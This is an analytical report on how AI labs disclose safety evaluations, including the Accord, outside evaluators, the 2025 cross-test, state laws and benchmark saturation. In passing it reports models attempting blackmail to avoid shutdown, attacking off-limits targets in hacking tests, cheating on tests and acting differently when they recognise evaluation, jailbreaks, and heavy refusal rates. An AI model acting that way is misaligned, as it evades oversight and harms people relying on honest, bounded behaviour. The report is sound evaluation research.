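OpenAI may have been matching Anthropic, which took its step a month earlier, but both companies had also made the same promise to the government. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

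Under the Accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them, and an independent board committee that receives all the reports. The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

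Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the Accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. Anthropic's October announcement cited both the Accord and its own earlier commitment. But the Accord can't be why either company took up the idea of embedded evaluators, because both committed to it before the signing. Amodei committed Anthropic in September, and Altman followed on 12 September, 17 days before the Accord was signed. Mowshowitz describes Altman's promise as a response to Anthropic's. NPR also mentions public alarm about the Hugging Face attack, and that alarm put pressure on OpenAI regardless of what Anthropic did.

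The Accord requires an outside evaluator but not employee-like access. OpenAI had used outside evaluators since GPT-4, so it could perhaps have met this requirement without embedding anyone. It seems likely that Anthropic's example and the recent incidents led Altman to make an ambitious promise, and that the Accord then gave OpenAI an easier standard to meet. This is an inference from dates and wording, as OpenAI hasn't explained the change. If the Accord were the main cause, the other four signatories should be bringing in evaluators on similar terms.

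### Dependence on access

An evaluator that needs a lab's permission to do its work has a conflict of interest even if it takes no money, because the lab could respond to a harsh report by refusing access for the next one. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally, but any organisation whose main work takes place inside a few labs depends on them operationally to some extent.

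Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and the ban on vetoes answers part of the criticism. METR has also published unwelcome findings about Anthropic, including its view that the company had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold, but Anthropic still decides whether METR comes back.

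Rivalry between labs may protect evaluators. If one lab dropped METR after a critical report, journalists would notice, and competitors that still worked with METR could use that to their advantage. Rivalry between evaluators could instead make them more lenient, as it may have done among credit rating agencies when Fitch expanded. Few organisations can do this work now, so a lab can't easily replace METR with a more lenient evaluator. But Anthropic is already working with SecureBio and Accenture and talking to several others.

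The best evidence on how to reduce this kind of conflict comes from factories in India. In the state of Gujarat, large polluting plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the regulator over two years and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

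The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in one group kept hiring their own auditors. In the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements to check them, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives and not from the kind of firm. Plants audited under the new system also cut their pollution by about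 0.2 standard deviations.

Nobody has shown that AI evaluators invent results as the Gujarat auditors did. METR has admitted to problems with emphasis and omissions, which are much milder. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment would be the easiest change to copy, because an independent body could draw evaluators from a vetted pool and let labs object only on security grounds. A central fund would help evaluators that accept payment. It would do less for METR and Transluce, which need money less than they need guaranteed access, such as a fixed term that a lab couldn't cut short after a bad report.

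Repeat measurements would work for some parts of an evaluation. A second team could rerun a sample of benchmark tests, or decide independently which of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts counted as cheating. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be much harder, because nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe the way an engineer measures chimney smoke. And in Gujarat the regulator could penalise a plant when an honest auditor found too much pollution, which probably explains why the plants cleaned up.

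## Whether labs copy each other's reporting standards

No regulator assigns evaluators to frontier labs, so when one lab publishes a better report or gives outsiders more access, its rivals largely decide for themselves whether to follow. Both sides of the argument about whether competition improves reporting expect some copying, but they disagree about whether labs will match their rivals' better reports or their omissions.

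Evidence of imitation could come from the order of events, similar content, or a lab's own reference to a rival. Order proves little by itself, because two labs may be responding to the same new danger or the same government summit. Similar content is more convincing when the shared detail is unusual. A stated reference is the best evidence, although a leading lab may exaggerate its influence and few companies like to admit they copied a competitor.

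| Practice | First mover | Followers and lag | Stated link to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card for a leading language model | OpenAI, March 2023 | Anthropic, July 2023 (4 months) | None apparent |
| Safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 (3 months); Google DeepMind, May 2024 (8 months); Meta, February 2025 (17 months) | Anthropic credits its own example |
| Long alignment assessment in a system card | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, parts of one from August 2025 (3 months); Google, parts of one by October 2026 (up to 17 months) | OpenAI discusses Anthropic's tests |
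| Safety tests on rivals' models | Anthropic, June 2025 | OpenAI, August 2025 (2 months) | Yes, in a joint exercise |
| Risk report | Anthropic, October 2025 (pilot) | No close equivalent apparent | None |
| Disclosure of break-ins during testing | OpenAI, 21 July 2026 | Anthropic, 30 July 2026 (9 days) | Yes |

The break-ins are the clearest case of labs copying each other's reporting. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and by 19 August every major lab had reported a cyber incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Once one lab admits to an accident, journalists can ask the others whether they have had one, and a lab that keeps quiet will look worse if the news comes out later.

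The evidence that labs copy each other is weaker for safety frameworks. Anthropic (2026) writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own, and counts this as a success for the race to the top. OpenAI's timing fits that account well, and Google DeepMind's fits it loosely. But METR had proposed the idea to the whole industry, so the labs may have drawn on a common source. Meta's timing has another explanation. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it and other companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and Meta published about a week before it opened.

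System cards also have a common source in the model cards that Google researchers had proposed by 2019. Which lab first published an alignment assessment is debatable, because OpenAI's 2024 cards for o1 already included Apollo Research's tests of whether the model would scheme against its users. Anthropic's 2025 assessment was new mainly in its length and range.

No other lab seems to have copied Anthropic's risk reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a practice run covering the models the company had deployed by summer 2025, and Anthropic published it with an internal review and a review by METR. Anthropic then required itself to publish such reports every three to six months. Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's joint risk report in 2026, but METR wrote it. A lab can adopt a safety framework with little effort because it is mostly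 a set of plans, whereas a risk report takes much more work, reveals more about the company, and has to be redone a few months later.

Unlike both of its main rivals, Google has also published no description of how Gemini should behave comparable to Claude's Constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec, as Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*.

### The cross-test of August 2025

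In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. They published the results together on 27 August. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so that the tests could run.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

| Area | What OpenAI wanted to know | Result |
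|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Does the model put its operator's instructions above a user's? | The Claude models did best when the two conflicted, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Jailbreaking | Do its trained-in safeguards withstand tricks? | The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Hallucination | Does it invent facts? | The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused less often but invented more |
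| Scheming | Does it deceive people to reach a goal? | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; Opus 4 with reasoning switched on and o4-mini did worse |

These results don't show an overall winner. On hallucination, for example, the ranking depends on how heavily you penalize a model for refusing a question it could have answered. OpenAI didn't allow web browsing in this test, which made models more likely to invent facts than in ordinary use.

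Some of the comparisons were also unfair in ways that are easy to miss. In the test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI replayed conversations that its testers had designed to defeat particular OpenAI models, which probably helped the Claude models. In one jailbreaking scenario, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automated grader. OpenAI disclosed both problems and warned against sweeping conclusions.

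Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), whistleblowing, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models appeared seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

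According to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an automated investigator examined each model 50 times, in conversations of about 100 turns. Researchers also built fictional scenarios by hand, and in some of them every model, including Anthropic's own, tried blackmail to avoid being shut down. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the results, which could have biased the findings towards Claude. The format of most tests may also have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Even so, one of them, o3, scored as better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most measures.

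Each company therefore published results that favoured its rival. This supports the view that competitors can improve the public record, since a lab has no reason to go easy on a rival's model and will usually notice if the rival treats the lab's own model unfairly. OpenAI also found that some of Anthropic's scenarios covered behaviour OpenAI hadn't concentrated on, such as whistleblowing.

The exercise carried little commercial risk for the companies, however. Both companies tested models that customers were already using, so a bad result could not stop a launch. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and could say that the new model greatly reduced several of the problems. Relations between the companies were also strained. Engadget notes that earlier that month, Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools over alleged violations of its terms.

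OpenAI and Anthropic seem not to have repeated their cross-tests. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists no second round among its posts up to July 2026. A study that month by Lynch and colleagues tested models from six developers, including OpenAI, but the other developers did not test Anthropic's models in return. In 2025, the two companies said cross-testing would help businesses choose between models, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. If customers had strongly demanded such comparisons, the labs would probably have run more of them. OpenAI also said that a lack of standard tools made it harder to run one lab's tests on another's models.

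### Copying downwards

Labs could also copy each other's lower standards. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its safety framework, came with a provision for something close to this. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company explains that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to do four things:

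- confirm rigorously that the risks in the world had really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

This wording is narrower than the press summary, which said OpenAI might release a critical-risk model if a rival already had. The reasoning behind it is that someone who wants help with a weapon can use the rival's unprotected model, so strict safeguards at OpenAI would prevent little harm. That is sound only if the rival's model is equally useful for the purpose and stays available. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that people have downloaded.

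Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. To illustrate one problem with invented numbers, suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 60%. OpenAI could let its own figure fall to 61% and still be more protective than the rival. The third condition might rule that out, but OpenAI itself would decide whether the condition was met. If every lab adopted the same rule, the least careful lab's safeguards would set the lower limit for all of them.

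Anthropic's 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and won't promise to follow the recommendations alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its influence. It admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", and it had introduced its existing safeguards alone at reasonable cost, so the change was a response to pressure it expected in the future.

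The policy still contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could take over AI research or dramatically speed it up.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
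| All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make that argument for theirs | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The third commitment is a written promise to match a competitor's stronger safeguards, but it would not require Anthropic to match a rival's better system card. The second requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so a single secretive one could prevent it from applying. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. It would rely partly on competitors' reports to decide what its commitments require, so those reports matter to its own conduct as well as to the public.

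Critics and defenders disagree about how much the revision changed. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that earlier versions already warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it wouldn't keep. GovAI hopes other companies will copy the risk reports, but fears they will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

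The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies on safety, reports that by June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached certain limits. Some of them cited competitors. The reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, told the institute that companies now plan to release systems even when this is demonstrably unsafe. Axios wrote in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the retreat suggests the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

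It is harder to say who copied whom. OpenAI published its clause ten months before Anthropic's revision, but if Karnofsky is right, Anthropic had similar language even earlier. The shared idea is distinctive enough to suggest influence, yet neither company credits the other. Four companies could also have reached the same conclusion separately because they all faced the same rivals.

For Anthropic, at least, the retreat did not extend to publishing, since it added risk reports in the same revision.

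There is little evidence that labs copy one another's gaps in reporting. Google and OpenAI both launched models without system or model cards in early 2025, but OpenAI did so first, and each company gave its own excuse. The two companies moved in opposite directions on manipulation. Fortune reported criticism that OpenAI's 2025 revision of its safety framework had made testing for disinformation voluntary, whereas Google DeepMind has since added manipulation to its own framework.

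### Why labs with the same rivals publish so differently

The Index shows how far apart the companies remain. Seven reviewers graded nine companies in July 2026, using public documents and a survey. Two of the six areas they graded are most relevant to published evaluations. "Risk assessment" covers dangerous-capability tests, elicitation, uplift trials and outside testing, and "information sharing" covers openness about models, risks and incidents.

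| Company | Country | Weights of main models | Overall score | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Closed | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | Mostly closed | 2.28 (C) | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | Mostly closed | 2.01 (C) | C+ | B− |
| Meta | US | Open until recently | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | Mostly open | 0.88 (D−) | F | D |
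| Alibaba Cloud | China | Mixed | 0.87 (D−) | F | D |
| xAI | US | Mostly closed | 0.65 (F) | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | China | Open | 0.47 (F) | F | D− |
| Mistral | France | Mixed | 0.33 (F) | F | D− |

The reviewers depended on what companies chose to disclose, so they couldn't always tell bad practice from bad reporting. This seriously weakens a ranking of safety, but it matters less for comparing how much companies publish. Reviewers also chose their own weights within each area.

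The leading labs' safety scores are converging, as all labs' scores should if every lab copied the best reports. In the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Anthropic and Google DeepMind were 0.88 points apart, and a year later the gap was 0.65. The average for the top three labs rose from 2.17 to 2.32 over that year, while the average for Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek went from 0.82 to 0.83. The questions changed between editions, so small differences mean little, but the lower group clearly didn't catch up. The institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025) had already described a growing divide in December 2025 and attributed it partly to limited disclosure.

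Two large changes are not visible in the lower group's average. Meta's score rose from 1.06 to 1.32, while xAI's fell from 1.23 to 0.65. The Future of Life Institute hopes its ranking will put reputational pressure on companies, but in 2026, for the first time, xAI did not answer the institute's survey.

A lab that releases its model's weights may feel less need to test the model in public, since anyone can now download it and do so. But the lab also has more reason to test thoroughly before release, because it can't take the model back or update its safeguards afterwards. Amodei has made this argument, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), though labs with closed models also stand to gain when open ones attract more scrutiny. The three best companies in the table mostly keep their weights closed, and DeepSeek, which releases them, does badly. However,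 xAI's main models are also closed, and it does worse than Z.ai.

Meta's 2026 safety report for Muse Spark fits the theory, because that model is closed. But the theory doesn't explain why Meta documented Llama 2 much better than Llama 4, since both were open.

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. All five American companies have a safety framework. The Chinese companies have published none, even though one of them, Z.ai, promised a framework at the Seoul summit. Mistral made the same promise, but the reviewers still urged it to publish a full framework.

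A company's country doesn't explain the differences among American companies, though. Anthropic and xAI are two points apart, about twice the gap between the American and Chinese averages. Some of the gap between countries may also come from the Index's method. Chinese companies disclose some things through a regulatory system that Western reviewers know less well, so the Index gave its panel a guide to it. Z.ai answered the survey, unlike xAI, and Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

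**Company culture** is the most natural explanation for xAI. It is an American company with mostly closed models and the same competitors as Anthropic, yet the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no tests of whether its models could automate AI research. Its apparent failure to publish a card for Grok 4.20 is consistent with this explanation. But the explanation is hard to test, because outsiders infer culture largely from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Culture also changes slowly, so it doesn't easily account for Meta's swings from one model to the next.

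The three companies with the best scores also have the most advanced models. They have more dangerous capabilities to report and the money to test them, and governments, journalists and large customers watch them more closely. They also compete most directly with one another, which would explain why their scores are converging. A company further behind can argue that stronger models are already on sale, much as OpenAI did when it published no system card for GPT-4.1.

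Of the four explanations, this one fits the table best, but xAI is again an exception. Amazon, which the Index doesn't grade, is another awkward case. It has a safety framework and ample money, and it scored close to Google on the Stanford transparency index, but its own models are well behind the frontier. It also sells Anthropic's models through its cloud business, so it can benefit from Anthropic's reputation for safety without building one for its own models. The Index also leaves out Moonshot, even though it is one of the Chinese labs whose models Lynch and colleagues tested.

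Market position and culture could both matter. A leading lab has stronger reasons to publish, but its managers still have to care about those reasons. The table covers only nine companies, so new management at xAI or a new flagship model from Alibaba could change which explanation fits better.

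## Whether law and the difficulty of measurement explain more than competition

Labs with the same competitors publish very different reports, so competition can't fully explain the differences. The third view is that reports change mainly because the law changes, the public starts paying attention, or researchers learn to measure something new.

Broken voluntary promises are good evidence for this view. Twenty companies agreed, at the Seoul summit or later, to publish safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with one in December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty had none that METR recognised. Vague promises also let Google and OpenAI launch models without model cards in 2025. A law can define its terms and punish companies that break it.

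Even a lab with no rivals would struggle to measure how dangerous its model was if its tests had stopped working. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) separates problems that science hasn't solved from failures to carry out what experts already agree on. Competition can't explain the unsolved problems, though it may explain some of the failures.

### What the rules require

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Before or when such a company deploys a new model, it must publish, in a system card or elsewhere,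 a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

SB 53's wording would have settled some of the arguments of 2025. Under the law, a company deploys a model when it lets others use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google could not easily have claimed that exception for a preview it was offering to students. OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model would have depended on the amount of computing power used to train it, which outsiders seldom know.

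SB 53 is much weaker on detail. A lab can comply without naming the checkpoint it tested, describing how it elicited the model's capabilities or giving a human baseline. It can also redact trade secrets if it describes the type of redaction and the reason for it, and keeps the unredacted text for five years. Those secrets are valuable mainly because the lab has competitors, so competition can still reduce the detail a lab publishes under the law.

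Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. The public can't obtain these summaries or incident reports through the state's public records law, though from 2027 the office will publish anonymised annual summaries of the incidents.

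New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original bill was too vague, and the final version is closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers will have to file disclosures, publish detailed risk management documents and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A new state office can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so New York could eventually require more detail than California.

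The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Most of the leading American labs signed at least its safety chapter, but Meta refused. For each of its riskiest models, a signatory must give the AI Office a full report on its tests and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk. It doesn't have to publish more than a summary, and it has to publish that only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

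| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Published | Sent to a regulator | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety framework; summary of risk assessments by launch | Summaries of risk from internal use; incidents | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Safety framework and risk documents | Disclosures; incidents | $1 million per violation |
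| EU Code | Voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding | Summaries where necessary | Full framework and model reports; incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (under the AI Act) |

The figure for New York comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The federal government opposes both state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

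### Cards before and after the rules

Reports seem to have started becoming more timely before January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, which is earlier than we would expect if the law were the main reason. Google had a model card ready when it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. By then, California's governor had signed SB 53, the AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models had begun, and UK lawmakers had publicly criticised Google over its previous report. Google may have been preparing for the law or responding to the criticism, but we can't tell which from the dates. The RAISE Act isn't in force yet, so it could only have affected reports through companies preparing for it.

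Even with the law in force, a developer may not publish a report for every model. xAI's Grok 4.20 seems to have come out after SB 53 took effect, and it apparently has no model card. SB 53 requires a report for a new or "substantially modified" model, but each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides what is substantial, so a company could treat a release as a minor update.

OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 also covered a more powerful Pro version. According to 4o4-ai's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, an unofficial summary, OpenAI generally treated GPT-5.5's results as "strong proxies" for the Pro version's. It tested GPT-5.5 Pro separately only where the extra computing power could materially affect the risks or safeguards. This saves work, but readers have to trust OpenAI's judgement about which tests it could skip.

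Some reports have improved in ways that SB 53 doesn't require. In 2025, OpenAI gave o3 a version of SecureBio's virology test that was too easy to show progress. In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used the format SecureBio recommends and reported the experts' average score. It also reported its own threshold of 31%, which is about what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. SecureBio's advice explains these changes better than SB 53 does, because the law requires only summaries.

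It is unclear whether California has enforced SB 53 against anyone. Only the attorney general can sue. In the invented example of a lab that loses $10 million of profit for each day of delay, the maximum fine for one violation is less than the lab would lose in two and a half hours. A public lawsuit could do more damage than the fine, particularly to a company about to sell shares.

SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing catastrophic risks if they report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. The list doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR, so the law probably does little to protect employees who speak to them.

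### What governments see before a release

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw both. The models returned on 1 July. An October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

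OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, to allow time to assess its capabilities. It released the model to the public on 9 July, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

Government access could improve testing without improving what the public can read. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials wouldn't explain how the framework works. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were withdrawn despite Anthropic's card of more than 300 pages, apparently after Amazon reported a jailbreak. Other labs might conclude that they should test more carefully or be more careful about what they disclose.

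The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't sell AI models, but it depends on labs for access and time. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, AISI found a universal jailbreak for dangerous hacking requests after six hours of expert red teaming. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, but AISI couldn't properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe, and that labs don't have to act on what government testers find.

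AISI was short of time again with GPT-6 Astra and couldn't finish testing how well monitors would catch the model misbehaving during long tasks. But OpenAI's card includes some unflattering results from AISI. In simulated hacking challenges with internet access apparently left on by accident, the model attacked targets it wasn't supposed to touch in 60 of 499 runs. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs.

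### Would a common rule make longer testing affordable?

In the invented example, a lab lost $220 million if it alone tested for another 30 days, but both labs gained if they both waited. A rule that makes every lab wait could therefore remove the penalty for testing longer, although the lab that finished first would still launch first.

SB 53 sets no minimum testing time, so a lab that tests for five days and publishes a summary at launch can comply just as fully as one that tests for two months. The law mostly removes the disadvantage of publishing on time, since large rivals have to do so too. It could also encourage the rushed reports that Greenblatt warns about. The EU Code asks signatories to give evaluators adequate time, but a lab and its evaluators may disagree about what is adequate.

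The US framework comes closer, since a lab can continue its own tests while the government examines the model. But participation is officially voluntary, and the review may take less than 30 days. If officials cleared one company's model in a week and held another's for a month, the second company would still be at a disadvantage. Smaller and foreign developers could also gain from a rule that didn't cover them.

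Regulation could also make competition more useful. Transformer reported that Representative Sam Liccardo refused to co-sponsor a federal AI bill because it lacked requirements to ensure "a race to the top, to safety". If a law required every lab to report the same tests in the same format, which none of the three rules does, customers could compare the results and labs would have more reason to compete on them.

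### Tests that models have outgrown

A test can help rule out danger only while a harmless model is likely to fail it. Researchers call a test saturated once every new model does well on it.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra contains several examples of how hard capabilities are to measure. The company retired two of its older hacking tests because they were saturated. On ExploitBench, one of the replacements, the model got full marks even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. OpenAI thinks the score may overstate the model's ability, because it may have learned about old software flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then exploited a different one from memory.

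Biology tests have a similar problem, and refusals make the scores harder to interpret. OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts each refusal as a correct answer.

| What the test covers | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
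| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

On the practical knowledge test, the adjustment decides whether the model passes the threshold. The test has 60 questions, so the two scores correspond to 38 correct answers and about 16 refusals. The model might have answered all of the refused questions correctly or none of them. Counting refusals as correct is cautious, but it lets a model score higher by refusing more. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* suggests that this explains the few large increases in the model's biology scores. OpenAI says much the same, and is considering retiring this test and the one on unpublished protocols because both may be saturated.

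OpenAI treated the model as above its "High" threshold for biological risk. For the more serious "Critical" threshold, it used four tests based on experimental data, three of them new, and the model fell short on all four. But OpenAI called its thresholds for these tests preliminary. It said the thresholds for the three new tests were difficult to choose and were based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The lack of a settled threshold is a scientific problem that a lab with no competitors would also face.

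Harder tests can also be more difficult to publish. OpenAI's experts had the model attack a real web browser without suggesting how to do it. The model took 29 hours to break into a version that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 to break into the official release. OpenAI withheld the browser's name and the details of the attack to protect people whose systems might still be vulnerable, a reason that has little to do with competition.

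### Models that recognise tests

Even a new and difficult test can give misleading results if the model recognizes that it is being evaluated. When Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, the model wrote about being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the very high setting.

Suppose a model misbehaves 2% of the time in real use and never when it recognises a test. If it recognised half its tests at random, researchers would observe misbehaviour about 1% of the time and could double that figure to estimate the real rate. But a model is probably more likely to recognise a test when the temptation to misbehave looks contrived, and those may be the cases researchers most want to observe.

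OpenAI tried to check how much its models' awareness of being tested affected its results. It had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the final step of 54,218 past coding tasks from inside the company in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra showed awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its severe misbehaviour was 53% less common than GPT-5.6 Sol's overall, and about 57% less common in tasks where neither model had mentioned being tested, so stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement. But a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and GPT-6 Astra is much better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

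Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but describing what the test measured changed its behaviour substantially, and correct and false descriptions had opposite effects.

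An informal experiment with Anthropic's newest model, Fable 5.2, fits this finding. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), the model cheated in 34% of runs of one test, but in 7% when the prompt opened by saying that the test measured agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and its author calls the results very tentative.

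Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that evaluation awareness also rose in Chinese models, within months, from almost nothing to nearly the American level. Neo Research did the research, which included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). Chinese companies publish few safety evaluations, so they had little commercial reason to train models to do well in them. Awareness may instead come with greater capability. The Chinese models might also have picked it up from American models, whose outputs US officials accuse Chinese companies of using for training.

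### How competition makes measurement harder

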